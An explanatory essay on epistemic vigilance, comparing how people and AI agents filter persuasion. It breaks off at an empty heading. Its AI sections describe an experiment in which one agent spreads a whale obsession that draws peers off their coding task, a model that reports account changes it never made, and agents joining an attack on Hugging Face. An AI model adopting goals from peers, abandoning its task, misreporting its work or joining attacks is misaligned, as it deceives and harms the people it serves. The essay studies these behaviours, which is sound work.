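# Epistemic vigilance and gullibility: how well people and AI agents filter persuasion

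## What vigilance, gullibility and goal contagion mean

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mechanisms by which the recipient of a message judges whether the message and its source deserve belief. Some cognitive scientists hold that these mechanisms evolved to protect against deception and work well enough that most mass persuasion fails. Critics point to cults, conspiracy theories and propaganda that did win people over. The dispute now also matters for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools over many steps and increasingly take messages from one another.

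A recent propaganda campaign failed in Hungary. Before the parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, the governing party, Fidesz, narrowed its campaign to a choice between war and peace, and claimed that Ukraine and its Western backers meant to draw Hungary into the fighting. Fidesz had a large media network and made heavy use of AI-generated video. Yet the share of Hungarians who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46% in 2025 to 29% in 2026, according to *Why State-Sponsored Disinformation Can Fail*, a study by the Budapest research institute Political Capital. Fidesz lost power after sixteen years. *Fidesz's political myths have lost their appeal*, the institute's report on a telephone poll of 1,000 adults in late March, found that 62% rejected the claim about Ukraine. Among undecided voters, 53% thought it false and 23% true.

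Both sides of the dispute can cite this case. The same poll found that 78% of Fidesz voters believed the claim, and that 37% of undecided voters blamed Ukraine for the tension between the two countries, while 28% blamed their own government. The same propaganda system had helped Fidesz win four elections in a row by large margins. In 2026 Fidesz faced a credible challenger, a ban on political advertising on the main online platforms, and voters unhappy with their living standards. The poll had no comparison group of Hungarians whom the campaign had not reached, so we can't tell from it whether Fidesz voters believed the claim because they heard it so often, or affirmed it because they were Fidesz voters.

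In the AI case, an experiment from *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), six agents worked on a shared software project. Unlike the others, one agent had instructions that gave it a deep love of whales and a drive to spread it. It could only send messages. In one run, with agents built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, it began by asking the others about their latest moment of insight, using whale and deep-sea imagery. An agent that had been writing functions for a simple cipher replied that code without purpose was just noise. Before long, an agent that had started with ordinary instructions was sending the others specifications of sperm whale clicks. The group wrote code for translating whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, although it had no email access and could not do so.

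The researchers had used another language model to refine the first agent's instructions over several generations, keeping the versions that spread best. So the run shows that ordinary conversation can draw a group of agents away from its task, but it is much weaker evidence about how often this would happen if nobody were trying to cause it.

### Vigilance, openness and gullibility

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) set out the idea in its present form in *Epistemic Vigilance*. A speaker may mislead by being mistaken or by being dishonest, and a vigilant recipient watches for both. The recipient checks the source (is the speaker knowledgeable and well-meaning?) and the content (does it fit with what I already know?). The paper describes vigilance as the opposite of blind trust, not of trust itself, and compares it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians can walk close together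 without worrying because each watches where the others are going, mostly without being aware of it, and pays more attention when someone starts to lurch about.

The account also depends on the distinction between understanding a message and accepting it. A person can understand what a salesman wants her to believe without believing it. Similarly, a reply showing that an AI agent has followed a peer's argument does not by itself show that the agent was persuaded.

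Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the paper, later preferred the name "open vigilance" for the same mechanisms, to stress that they let good information in as well as keep bad information out. On this view, rejecting a true warning is also a failure. In *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* (2021), Mercier describes the mechanisms as leading us to reject messages that clash with our prior beliefs unless the source has earned our trust or offers good arguments.

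Gullibility means accepting harmful or false messages through undue trust. A patient who buys a worthless cure from a stranger with no evidence has trusted too much, but one who follows a good doctor's mistaken advice has acted sensibly and been unlucky. Counting a population's false beliefs therefore does not measure its gullibility, although people on both sides of the argument are tempted to use the count that way.

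### Belief, behaviour and goals

A message can change what people say they believe, what they do, or what they are trying to achieve. Studies usually measure only one of these, and readers then cite the result as evidence for another.

Mercier bases his own case partly on the gap between what people say they believe and how they behave. He argues that people hold most popular false beliefs "reflectively", meaning that the beliefs have little effect on what else they think or do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he contrasts two believers in a conspiracy. An employee who has seen her boss shredding documents keeps quiet because she fears for her job or even her life. Someone who says that an all-powerful, evil CIA organised the September 11 attacks does so freely, without expecting the CIA to come for him. If Mercier is right, surveys of conspiracy belief make people look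 more gullible than they are. But his argument could excuse nearly any false belief that people have not yet acted on, so each case needs evidence of how the believers behave.

Some studies look for both kinds of change. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) examined attitudes and voting in the 2016 American election and found that the Russian accounts had changed neither.

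The gap between what a language model says and what it does can be very wide. *Correction or Manipulation* (Basta, Haghighi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in two settings. Simulated users first pressed the models to change their answers to exam-style questions. Similar users then pressed the same models, acting as customer-support agents, to change account details without proper verification. Llama 3.3 70B gave up correct answers in at least 96% of conversations under pressure, but as a support agent it made no unauthorised changes in 960 conversations. Ministral 8B failed in another way. In a fifth of its conversations with properly verified customers, it reported a change that it had not made, so a test of only what the models said would have misjudged both.

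Goals are harder to observe than either, because a single act under pressure does not show that the recipient has adopted one. A recipient that has adopted a goal keeps working towards it after the original message is gone, and finds steps towards it that nobody suggested. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore distinguish messages that implant a belief or goal from messages that only compel a particular action. Both kinds of message can spread.

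### Discrimination and readiness to accept

A recipient may accept many false messages because it is bad at telling them from true ones, or because it accepts most messages of any kind. If one recipient accepts 60% of the false messages it gets and another accepts 10%, the first may also accept a lot of good information that the second rejects. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, separates these two causes.

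The model imagines that each message produces in the recipient some degree of conviction that it is sound. Good messages produce more conviction on average than bad ones, but the two distributions overlap. The recipient accepts whatever exceeds a threshold, which the theory calls the criterion. Discrimination, written d', is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in units of their common standard deviation. Readiness to accept depends on where the threshold lies, and the measure c gives its position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Let H be the share of good messages that the recipient accepts, and F the share of bad ones. Then

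d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d' of zero means that the recipient accepts good and bad messages equally often. A negative c means that it accepts readily, and a positive c that it is reluctant.

Here are two recipients, with the figures worked out.

| | Good messages accepted (H) | Bad messages accepted (F) | d' | c |
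|---|---|---|---|---|
| First recipient | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| Second recipient | 30% | 10% | 0.76 | 0.90 |

The gap between H and F is 20 percentage points for both recipients. The second has a somewhat higher d' because the normal curve is thin at its ends, so getting from 10% to 30% takes a larger shift than getting from 60% to 80%. Still, the two differ modestly in discrimination and greatly in threshold. If the first recipient kept its discrimination and adopted the second's threshold, it would accept about 27% of good messages and 12% of bad ones, nearly the same as the second. The first recipient looks gullible mainly because its threshold for accepting messages is low.

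Which recipient is better off depends on how many of the messages they hear are good, so no single threshold suits every environment. If 90 messages in 100 are good, the first recipient accepts 72 good ones and 6 bad, and the second accepts 27 good ones and 1 bad. Most of us would rather be the first. If 90 in 100 are bad, the first accepts 8 good ones and 54 bad, and the second accepts 3 good ones and 9 bad. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) makes a related point, defining calibrated vigilance as scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be.

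These measures require a study to include both good and bad messages, and someone to sort them independently of the recipient's verdict. Studies of persuasion often don't meet these requirements. The Hungarian poll measured how many people accepted some false claims, but not how many would have accepted a comparable true one from the same source, so nobody can compute a d' from it. The formulas also assume that conviction varies equally for good and bad messages, which Basta and colleagues adopt for their models without testing.

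### The persuasion rate

Field studies of advertising and propaganda usually compare people who were more exposed to a message with people who were less exposed, and ask how differently the two groups behaved. The raw difference can mislead, because many people in the "exposed" group may never have seen the message, and many others would have done what it asked anyway. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of the evidence from economics and neighbouring fields, therefore report results as a persuasion rate, a measure they take from a 2007 paper by Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan. It estimates the share of those reached by a message, and not already convinced, whom it moves to act:

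persuasion rate = (difference in behaviour ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced

Suppose a television channel favours one candidate. In towns that carry it, 60% of people watch it and 52% vote for the candidate. In other towns, 20% still watch it and 50% vote for the candidate. Without the channel, 49% would vote for the candidate, which leaves 51% to persuade. The two groups of towns differ by 2 percentage points in votes and 40 in viewing, and 2 divided by 40 is 0.05. Dividing 0.05 by 0.51, the share left to persuade, gives about 0.10. So the channel persuaded roughly 10% of the people it could have persuaded, even though the vote differed by only 2 points.

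Nobody observes the 49% directly. If watching the channel adds 5 points among people who watch it, the 20% who watched in the comparison towns account for one point of those towns' 50%, which leaves 49%. Where the comparison group saw little of the message, researchers often skip this subtraction and use that group's behaviour as the baseline.

The correction can be large. In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received it, and 80% would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 50%.

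Large corrections may be unreliable, though, because the derivation assumes that exposure is random and that the message works equally well on everyone it reaches. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* defines the causal rate as the chance that someone who would not have acted without the message acts with it, and shows that the usual formula often overstates this rate. The persuasion rate also doesn't measure whether the message was true. DellaVigna and Gentzkow count informative messages as persuasion too, so a high rate can reflect well on the audience, as when people heed an accurate health warning. The measure does provide a common scale for behaviour, so the effect of an election flyer can be compared with that of, say, Nazi radio propaganda.

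### AI agents and the goals they take up

An AI agent is a trained language model with a program around it. The program gives the model text, and the model writes either a reply or a command, such as to run a file or message a colleague. The program carries out the command, adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. Whoever deploys the agent normally writes its system prompt, which contains its standing instructions. The agent's context is everything the model can read at a given moment: the system prompt, the task, the results so far, and any messages from other agents. Many systems clear the context between sessions, so agents keep notes for themselves in memory files. Papadopoulos and colleagues modelled one of their set-ups on the popular agent program OpenClaw. Each agent in it has a file for such notes, MEMORY.md, and another, SOUL.md, whose contents the program inserts into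 the system prompt. The agent can edit both files, so a passing remark from another agent can end up among its standing instructions if it writes the remark into SOUL.md.

Agents often take on tasks from one another, as they must to work together. An agent that fixes a bug because a peer asked it to is still serving the project, whereas the whale enthusiasts had let a new aim displace it. Even so, it is not clear that they had changed what they *ultimately* pursue. The experiment left the trained model untouched, and an agent that started again with clean files would presumably have gone back to its coding. Some of them may have been playing along with an odd conversation. To test for adoption, another language model scored each agent's final memory file from 0 to 3, and only a 3, for clear advocacy of the cause, counted. That score is reasonable evidence that the aim would carry over into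 the next session, but poor evidence that the agent's ultimate goals had changed.

Goal contagion occurs when an AI agent takes up a goal from another agent's messages and then passes it on or acts on it. An agent does not take up a goal just by summarising a peer's manifesto for its user. The transmission probability is the chance that one contact between a carrier of the goal and a fresh agent makes the fresh agent a carrier too. If that chance is one in five, a goal will tend to keep spreading when each carrier meets more than five fresh agents. Goal contagion is now a possibility outside experiments too. Greenblatt (2026) reports that 700 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 after sharing a message board.

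Each fresh agent is a recipient and, like a person, may be good or bad at telling which messages to accept, and may accept messages readily or reluctantly overall. It is unclear whether this filtering would keep transmission low enough for goals to die out, and whether it could do so for harmful goals without also making agents reject legitimate requests. Many agents may also fail on the same message because they share a model, training or a prompt. The average transmission probability could therefore be low even if one message works on every copy of a model.

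## The evolutionary argument for filters, and objections to it

The argument that people must have working filters began with research on animals. In 1978 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs proposed that an animal signals to change others' behaviour to its own advantage, whether or not the signal is accurate. Their second paper, in 1984, gave more weight to recipients, which also evolve and get better at predicting what a signaller will do. Signallers and recipients may share some interests, but seldom all of them.

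Sperber and colleagues, building on a 2001 paper by Dan Sperber, apply similar reasoning to human speech:

1. A speaker gains by getting the recipient to think or act in a certain way, and sometimes a lie will do this better than the truth. The recipient gains only from information that is true and relevant.
2. If recipients lost by listening, on average and in the long run, natural selection would favour those who ignored what they heard. Speakers would then gain nothing by talking, and communication would collapse.
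3. People talk constantly and depend heavily on what others tell them, so recipients must on average gain.
4. Recipients must therefore be able to adjust their trust well enough to keep the harm from deception below the benefit of true messages.

The last step needs the most support, because other things besides vigilance can keep signals honest. A peacock's tail takes so much energy to grow that only a healthy bird can manage an impressive one, so peahens can rely on it without further checks. Biologists call such a signal a handicap. But lying usually takes no more effort than telling the truth, as the philosopher Kourken Michaelian notes in *The evolution of testimony* (2013), so speech needs some other safeguard.

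The conclusion is also limited because it concerns an average over all messages. Suppose someone gains 1 unit of benefit from each of 990 everyday messages, such as news of a road closure, and loses 40 units from each of ten pieces of propaganda. She is still 590 units better off for listening. So the argument gives good reason to expect some filtering, but little reason to expect the filtering to work against any particular kind of message. The argument also relies on natural selection, and whether AI agents have any comparable history is a separate question.

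### How the filters would work

Checking a message against everything one knows would take far too long. Sperber and colleagues suggest a quicker method. A recipient has to recall some related knowledge to understand a remark at all, and can use the same knowledge to notice that the remark doesn't fit. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, we dismiss the claim. If a man we took for 22 tells us he is 29, we correct our guess. When a trusted friend contradicts something we are sure of, we have to revise either the belief or our trust in the friend, and we may have to think about which. The check uses only the beliefs that the remark brings to mind, so it misses false claims that fit those beliefs.

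Recipients also judge the source's competence and benevolence, both of which can vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan may be a good guide to Japanese prints in general, but not when she is trying to sell one. Such fine judgements take effort, so people fall back on general impressions, which they form very quickly. In an experiment by Janine Willis and Alexander Todorov, some people saw faces for a tenth of a second and others for as long as they liked. The two groups' ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73. Michaelian objects that this shows only that the impressions are fast and stable, not that they are accurate. For example, people tend to trust baby-faced strangers more, though there seems to be no reason to think such strangers are more trustworthy.

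A speaker who lacks the listener's trust can still offer reasons. Suppose Andy doubts that his friend Steve has a girlfriend, and Barbara mentions that Steve keeps going to New York. Andy need not take her word for the conclusion, since he can judge for himself whether it follows. Sperber and Mercier think that reasoning evolved mainly for such exchanges, to produce arguments for wary listeners and to evaluate other people's arguments. This would explain why people are so one-sided when they look for reasons. That bias need not do much harm when others disagree and object, but in a group whose members already agree, nobody checks the arguments, and discussion can move everyone towards a more extreme position.

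Mercier argues that disrupting these mechanisms should make us "not more gullible but more stubborn". This contradicts the common view of deception as an arms race, like the one between computer viruses and security software, in which an exhausted or distracted person would be as defenceless as a computer without its updates. His article in the magazine Reason, *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, compares openness to messages with openness to foods. Koalas eat only eucalyptus leaves, while rats and humans will try almost anything that looks edible and so have had to become much more careful about what makes them ill. Similarly, he argues, our ancestors responded to a few fixed signals, and openness to new kinds of message evolved together with vigilance. If the newer mechanisms were disrupted, we should return to the older conservatism.

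There is some evidence that people start out conservative. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues report in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* that people with no other information give their own opinion more weight than someone else's. But this concerns people whose minds are working normally. A tired customer still understands the salesman, and may have lost only the energy to argue with him. We can't tell from the analogy with diet whether openness or vigilance would fail first.

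Porot and Mandelbaum argue the opposite in *Belief*. In their account, animals formed beliefs long before language, mostly from perception, which rarely misled them, so accepting information became automatic. The ability to reject information came later, as communication grew more complex. Rejection takes effort, so it fails when people are distracted. Porot and Mandelbaum rely partly on Daniel Gilbert's experiments with distracted readers, but Sperber and Mercier dispute what those experiments show. Both histories are plausible and fit the fact that people today can accept some claims and reject others, so only experiments can show what people do when overloaded.

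### When a filter is worth its cost

Whether filtering pays at all depends on how honest the speakers are, and a simple model shows how. Let p be the share of messages that are true. Believing a true message gains the recipient b, believing a false one loses c, and ignoring a message yields nothing. A recipient who believes everything can expect, per message,

pb − (1 − p)c

A recipient with a filter accepts a share h of the true messages and f of the false ones, and pays k in effort for each message. She can expect

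hpb − f(1 − p)c − k

Suppose a false message does four times as much harm as a true one does good (b = 1, c = 4). The filter accepts 90% of true messages and 20% of false ones, and using it lowers the payoff by 0.05.

| Share of messages that are true | Believe everything | Filter | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2.00 | −0.17 | Ignore all messages |
| 70% | −0.50 | 0.34 | Filter |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.68 | Filter |
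| 97% | 0.85 | 0.80 | Believe everything |

With these values, listening with the filter is worthwhile once more than 50% of messages are true, while blind acceptance is worthwhile only above 80%. Above about 95%, blind acceptance does better than the filter, because the few false messages the filter catches no longer make up for the effort it takes and the true messages it rejects.

Michaelian finds two versions of the evolutionary argument in the work of Sperber and colleagues, and each fits a different range in the model. In the first, communication would collapse without vigilance, which happens in the model when between 50% and 80% of messages are true. In the second, people would gain from listening even without vigilance but would gain more by filtering, which happens when between 80% and 95% are true. Michaelian thinks real conversation is more honest than either version requires.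 In his view, communication is reliable mainly because speakers are honest, and recipients' vigilance adds only a little.

### Honest speakers or vigilant recipients

His main evidence is that people are bad at spotting lies. Across many experiments, they correctly tell lies from honest statements about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If they favour neither answer, that corresponds to a d' of about 0.2. The filter in the model has a d' of about 2.1, which looks very optimistic by comparison.

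Michaelian also cites studies in which most people report lying rarely, although a few lie a great deal. He admits that these studies are too limited to settle the matter, and adds that most speakers must be honest because communication has survived even though recipients can hardly detect lies. This is almost the reverse of the original argument, which starts from the temptation to lie and infers that recipients must be vigilant. Either honesty or vigilance could explain why communication has survived, so its survival doesn't show which argument is right.

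The communication researcher Timothy Levine does allow for some vigilance. He has suggested that most liars give nothing away, while a few are so transparent that almost anyone can catch them. People could then trust by default and start checking only when a speaker behaves oddly. Someone who believed every honest statement and caught 8 lies in 100 would score 54% in an experiment where half the statements were lies. In the model, ignoring the small effort of occasional checks, this person gets 0.86 if 97% of messages are true, slightly more than with blind acceptance, but loses 0.40 if 70% are true. Light checking therefore works well among honest speakers but gives little protection elsewhere.

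There are reasons to be careful with the 54% figure. In the typical experiment, people watch videotaped statements by strangers, so they cannot check the facts or draw on what they know of the speaker. Michaelian answers that studies of people in close relationships have not found much better detection. But these studies also test whether people can catch a lie as they hear it, and a listener may protect herself just as well by discovering the lie later and not trusting the liar again. Michaelian also limits his argument to honesty, and leaves open how well people recognise speakers who are sincere but mistaken.

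In a reply to Michaelian, *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013), Sperber argues that speakers' honesty is largely an effect of vigilance. In the model, this means that p, the share of messages that are true, is not fixed. If everyone stopped filtering, a lie that used to succeed one time in five would succeed every time. Unless something else restrained speakers, more people would find it worth lying, and once p fell below about 95%, filtering would be worthwhile again.

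Michaelian thinks that other things deter lying. Liars risk losing their reputation, most of them feel bad about lying, and lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth. A contribution to Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* distinguishes deterrents from handicaps: deterrents burden those who deceive, while handicaps burden honest signallers. But some of the deterrents seem to need vigilant recipients. A liar loses her reputation only if people find out and remember. Much of the mental effort goes into keeping the story consistent and watching the listener's reaction, which would be pointless if nobody checked. Michaelian does not count later discovery as vigilance, because he reserves the word for catching deception as it happens. If vigilance includes judging whether a source deserves belief, remembering who lied is clearly part of it, so the disagreement is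 partly about how to define the word.

Vigilance may even help explain why people feel bad about cheating. *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance* (2016) starts from the finding that people cheat when they have a clear incentive, but usually only by a little. Its explanation is that our ancestors competed to be chosen as partners, and when the people choosing were good at telling real goodwill from fake, the best way to look trustworthy was to be trustworthy. Among the Martu, an Aboriginal Australian people, hunters most often chose the most generous partners for joint hunts, not the most skilled. This supports the idea that people attend to a partner's character, though generosity with meat is much easier to observe than honesty.

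Sperber's reply seems right about the long run, since if listeners never checked for honesty, speakers could easily exploit them. But Michaelian may well be right that in a typical conversation the listener checks very little and relies on the speaker having reasons not to lie. If so, people are poorly prepared for speakers who lack those reasons.

### Learning what one cannot check

People learn many things from others that they cannot evaluate themselves. A child whose elders soak and dry a bitter root for days before eating it cannot tell which steps remove the poison. If she skips the ones that look useless, she may fall ill years later and never know why. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich, who study how culture evolves, have argued that people evolved a conformist bias, a tendency to adopt the behaviour and attitudes of the majority.

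In the payoff model, a recipient who cannot tell good practices from bad ones accepts both equally often, so h equals f. Her filter takes effort but does not raise the share of good practices among those she accepts. If the local culture is worth copying on balance, she does best to copy all of it, including some practices that are useless or harmful.

Sperber and colleagues accept part of this. They note that going along with the accepted view can be prudent, and that people may do so without firmly believing it. They also suggest that vigilance works mainly on what people hear face to face. If a hundred neighbours repeat a claim they all heard from one preacher, their repetition adds little evidence, but listeners rarely notice this when the claim spreads across a whole society. Long chains of retelling cause a similar problem. If each person passes a story on correctly nine times in ten,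 it survives five retellings intact only about 59% of the time.

Reputations can grow in the same way, well beyond what direct experience would support. A follower who finds a revered teacher's words absurd can either doubt the teacher or assume that she has not understood and wait for someone to interpret. Sperber and colleagues think people often do the second, and that many religious beliefs are only half understood for this reason. They conclude that individual vigilance does not stop false ideas and undeserved reputations from spreading through entire populations. They think institutions such as courts, professional examinations and scientific peer review can do better, though some institutions exist to protect a dogma.

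Mercier added the claim that mass persuasion fails, which the 2010 theory does not imply. He makes it most fully in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He rejects the idea that people simply follow the majority or prestigious people. On his web page for the book, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, he treats false rumours and quack medicine as bugs in mechanisms that otherwise work well. In *Reason* he argues that most misconceptions spread because they appeal to intuition, and that their promoters' skill matters little. Vaccination, for instance, seems strange to begin with, so people put up little resistance to the claim that it is dangerous.

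*Book Review*, a review on the anthropology blog Traditions of Conflict, objects that if people reject claims that clash with their views, they are also likely to be credulous about claims that fit them, and a deceiver can choose his message accordingly. This objection seems fair, because a filter that compares claims with prior beliefs is only as reliable as those beliefs. It protects people least when a whole audience shares the same mistake.

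### Filters built for small groups

Evolved filters may also misfire because people now live in a very different world. *Institutions of epistemic vigilance*, a study of the newspaper press, describes an earlier setting in which people who spread false information risked losing their influence, and notes how much this has changed over the past 200 years. *Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, published by the Hungarian research network HUN-REN, describes signals as reliable when bluffers would lose more than they gained. A villager who lied to her neighbours could lose a great deal, but an anonymous account or a foreign government loses almost nothing by lying. Michaelian concedes in a footnote that trusting by default may have suited small groups and may no longer suit us.

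The direction in which the filters would fail is less obvious. Mercier expects them to reject too much, because strangers on a screen have not earned our trust over years and we often can't follow their arguments. Scientists and journalists therefore struggle to get even true messages across. But persuaders can imitate the signs of a trustworthy source. Around 1850 Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, approached strangers in New York and Philadelphia, pretended to be an old acquaintance and asked whether they would trust him with their watches. Mercier thinks that many of Thompson's victims did not fully trust him but were afraid of making a scene. The reviewer at Traditions of Conflict thinks that opportunities like this make deception common. He accepts that people are not especially gullible, and suspects that vigilance has led deceivers to put on more elaborate performances,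 as when rival shamans compete to convince onlookers of their powers.

Filtering is also less worthwhile when little depends on the belief. One voter's mistake about foreign policy rarely harms her, and being right rarely benefits her. Suppose that b and c both fall to a tenth of their earlier values while filtering takes the same effort. Filtering is then the best policy only if between about 76% and 82% of messages are true. Below that range she does better to ignore all such messages, and above it to believe them all without checking. People do seem to save effort in this way. Sperber and colleagues, for example, expect almost no vigilance towards a radio report on a sport the listener doesn't follow. Mercier could reply that beliefs accepted with so little checking seldom lead people to do anything difficult or risky. But voting is easy and carries little risk for the voter, and many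 careless votes can add up to a bad government.

The mismatch also limits what evidence from modern media can show about evolution. Propaganda may fail because people have good filters or because they ignore what doesn't concern them, and it may succeed even if their filters worked well in villages. Porot and Mandelbaum add that Mercier's discussion of fake news relies on pro-Trump articles from 2015 and 2016. They point to four countries in the Sahel, where WhatsApp users were more hostile to France than non-users, and frequent users more hostile than occasional ones. This is weak evidence of persuasion, since people who already disliked France may have been more drawn to the groups where fake news circulates. But they are right that results from one American election may not hold elsewhere.

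### What each view predicts

The views differ most clearly on what happens when people are distracted, when many speakers repeat claims from one source, and when a speaker has little to lose by lying.

| View | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Mercier's open vigilance | Messages that contradict people's beliefs rarely move them unless trust or good arguments support them. Distraction makes people more stubborn. | Unwelcome propaganda with a high persuasion rate; distracted people accepting claims that matter to them |
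| Sperber and colleagues' vigilance | People discriminate fairly well face to face, and poorly when a claim reaches them through a whole society. | Poor discrimination even when people know the speaker and can check the facts |
| Michaelian's honest speakers | People trust by default and detect few lies, so they do badly wherever liars gather. | Ordinary people reliably telling honest strangers from dishonest ones |
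| Conformist learning | People adopt majority views, especially where they cannot judge for themselves. | People giving the majority no extra weight when they are unsure |
| Porot and Mandelbaum's automatic acceptance | Distraction and repetition both increase belief. | Distraction leaving belief unchanged, or reducing it |

A low persuasion rate would fit Mercier's view but would not rule out the others. Michaelian could say that the audience had already learned to distrust that source, and a defender of conformist learning could say that people were following neighbours who disagreed with the message. Cult recruitment may be a better test between Mercier's view and Michaelian's, because recruits meet practised deceivers in person and often have time to check what they are told.

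## Laboratory experiments on whether people filter what they are told

Mercier expects distraction to make people more stubborn, while Porot and Mandelbaum expect it to make them believe more of what they are told.

### Distraction and automatic belief

The experiments that Porot and Mandelbaum rely on grew out of an old disagreement between Descartes and Spinoza. Descartes thought that we first understand a claim and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that we accept a claim in the act of understanding it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990), in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, saw that the two accounts predict different mistakes when something interrupts the listener. If Spinoza was right, an interrupted listener may never reach the second step and so keep believing false claims. If Descartes was right, there is no reason to expect more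 mistakes about false claims than about true ones.

In the first study, 35 students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", supposedly about words in the Hopi language. After most statements, the word "true" or "false" appeared on the screen. Sometimes a tone then sounded, and the student had to press a button quickly. At the end, the students tried to recall which statements were true.

| | No interruption | Interruption |
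|---|---|---|
| True statements recalled as true | 55% | 58% |
| True statements recalled as false | 22% | 17% |
| False statements recalled as false | 55% | 35% |
| False statements recalled as true | 21% | 33% |

Interruption harmed memory only for the false statements, as Spinoza's account predicts. The students do not seem to have said "true" whenever they were unsure, because they answered "false" to 8% of the statements they had never seen and "true" to only 3%. But the evidence is rather thin. Each student had just two interrupted false statements, so the lower right-hand figures rest on about 70 answers. And although correct rejections fell by 20 percentage points, mistaken acceptances rose by only 12. The rest of the drop came from students who said they had no information about the statement or had never seen it.

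A second study, with usable data from 18 students, used smiling men instead of statements, and their happiness was supposedly either real or faked. When students were not interrupted, they later judged 60% of the real smiles and 35% of the faked ones to be sincere. When interrupted, they judged 65% of both kinds to be sincere, so they could no longer tell them apart. Warning them before a face appeared that its smile was false did not help. In a third study, 30 students learned about an imaginary animal called a glark. Merely speed-reading a false statement about glarks made them more likely to call it true about ten seconds later.

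Gilbert, Romin Tafarodi and Malone then tested a more everyday situation in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants acted as trial judges and read two crime reports, with true sentences in black and false ones in red. The false sentences made one crime look worse and the other milder. While reading, half of the participants also had to search a stream of digits for the number five. According to Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on rationality, these distracted readers recommended an average of 5.83 years in prison when the false sentences made the crime look milder, and nearly twice as long when they made it look worse. The other readers averaged 6.03 and 7.03 years.

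In *Believe It or Not*, Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) suspected that the Hopi result came from the choice of statements. Learning that a twyrin isn't a doctor gives the reader nothing to remember except "not", whereas learning that a man doesn't own a television tells us something about him, perhaps that he is bookish. They showed 20 students faces with 48 statements, each marked true or false of the person pictured. Interruption again led students to recall false statements as true, but only for statements that are uninformative when false, such as "drinks tea for breakfast". It made no difference for statements that are informative when false.

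Their second experiment examined how people treat a statement before they know whether it is true. Sixteen students read, for example, that a man thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was an English word. They recognised words like "optimist" in 626 milliseconds if they knew the statement was true, 721 if they knew it was false, and 698 if they did not know yet. People who believed every statement until told otherwise should have been about as fast when they did not know as when they knew the statement was true.

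Sperber and colleagues conclude that Gilbert's students had no reason to spend effort on facts from which nothing followed. They also argue that the idea of trust by default is incomplete, because someone who starts checking only when the circumstances call for it must already be watching for those circumstances. They suggest instead that people may understand a message and assess its trustworthiness at the same time. Four experiments by Richter, Schroeder and Woehrmann, in *You don't have to believe*, fit this suggestion. Readers rejected false statements efficiently, even under distraction, when they had firm background knowledge.

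The sentencing study is harder to explain away, because its false sentences mattered to the verdict. Pantazi, Kissine and Klein (2018), in *The Power of the Truth Bias*, reran it in French. In their first version, 74 students heard one actor read the true sentences and another the false ones, while half of the students counted forms of the verb *avoir*. Both groups were harsher on the man whose crime the false sentences made sound worse, by 0.57 standard deviations without distraction and 0.48 with it. A second version, in which 43 students read from a screen, was closer to the original and gave differences of 1.00 and 1.35. The increase with distraction is in the direction Gilbert would expect, but the sample was too small to tell it from chance. The distracted students responded correctly on only 18% of the digit trials, so they may have put little effort into them.

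So distraction may not matter much, and full attention protects people less than Gilbert's account implies. The result doesn't support Mercier's view either, because distraction did not make the students more stubborn. The students probably weren't gullible, though, because they didn't trust the second speaker unduly. They knew from the start that everything he or she said was false. They failed to keep the false details separate from a story that those details fitted, much as jurors may struggle to disregard evidence when a judge tells them to.

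### Whom children trust

Children start to filter information by its source early, but some of the skills involved develop later than others. In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) ran three studies with children aged three to five. The three-year-olds preferred information from a kind speaker to information from a mean one, but children did not understand that what a known liar said was false until they were four. At about four, they also began to recognise when someone who meant to deceive them was lying, and they kept getting better at this until about six.

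Younger children can be very trusting. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes a game in which a child had to find a sticker under one of two bowls. A partner who wanted the sticker pointed to the empty bowl ten times in a row. The three-year-olds never learned to pick the other bowl, although they saw each time where the sticker really was and the experimenter had called the partner "tricky". Yet children of that age reject a claim that contradicts what they can see. When an experimenter told them outright that an informant's claim was not true, they also worked out where the object was.

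Three-year-olds can apparently handle falsehoods but don't expect them. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2017), in *Optimistic expectations about communication explain children's difficulties in hiding, lying, and mistrusting*, trace this to a trusting stance that supports communication. Mascaro and Morin add that such trust suits a child who depends on caregivers, and that children revise it at about the age when they begin to spend more time with peers. On this account, trust comes first, and wariness follows when speakers' interests start to diverge from the child's. This fits Michaelian's picture fairly well, although the researchers are on Sperber's side of the argument.

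### Advice from other people

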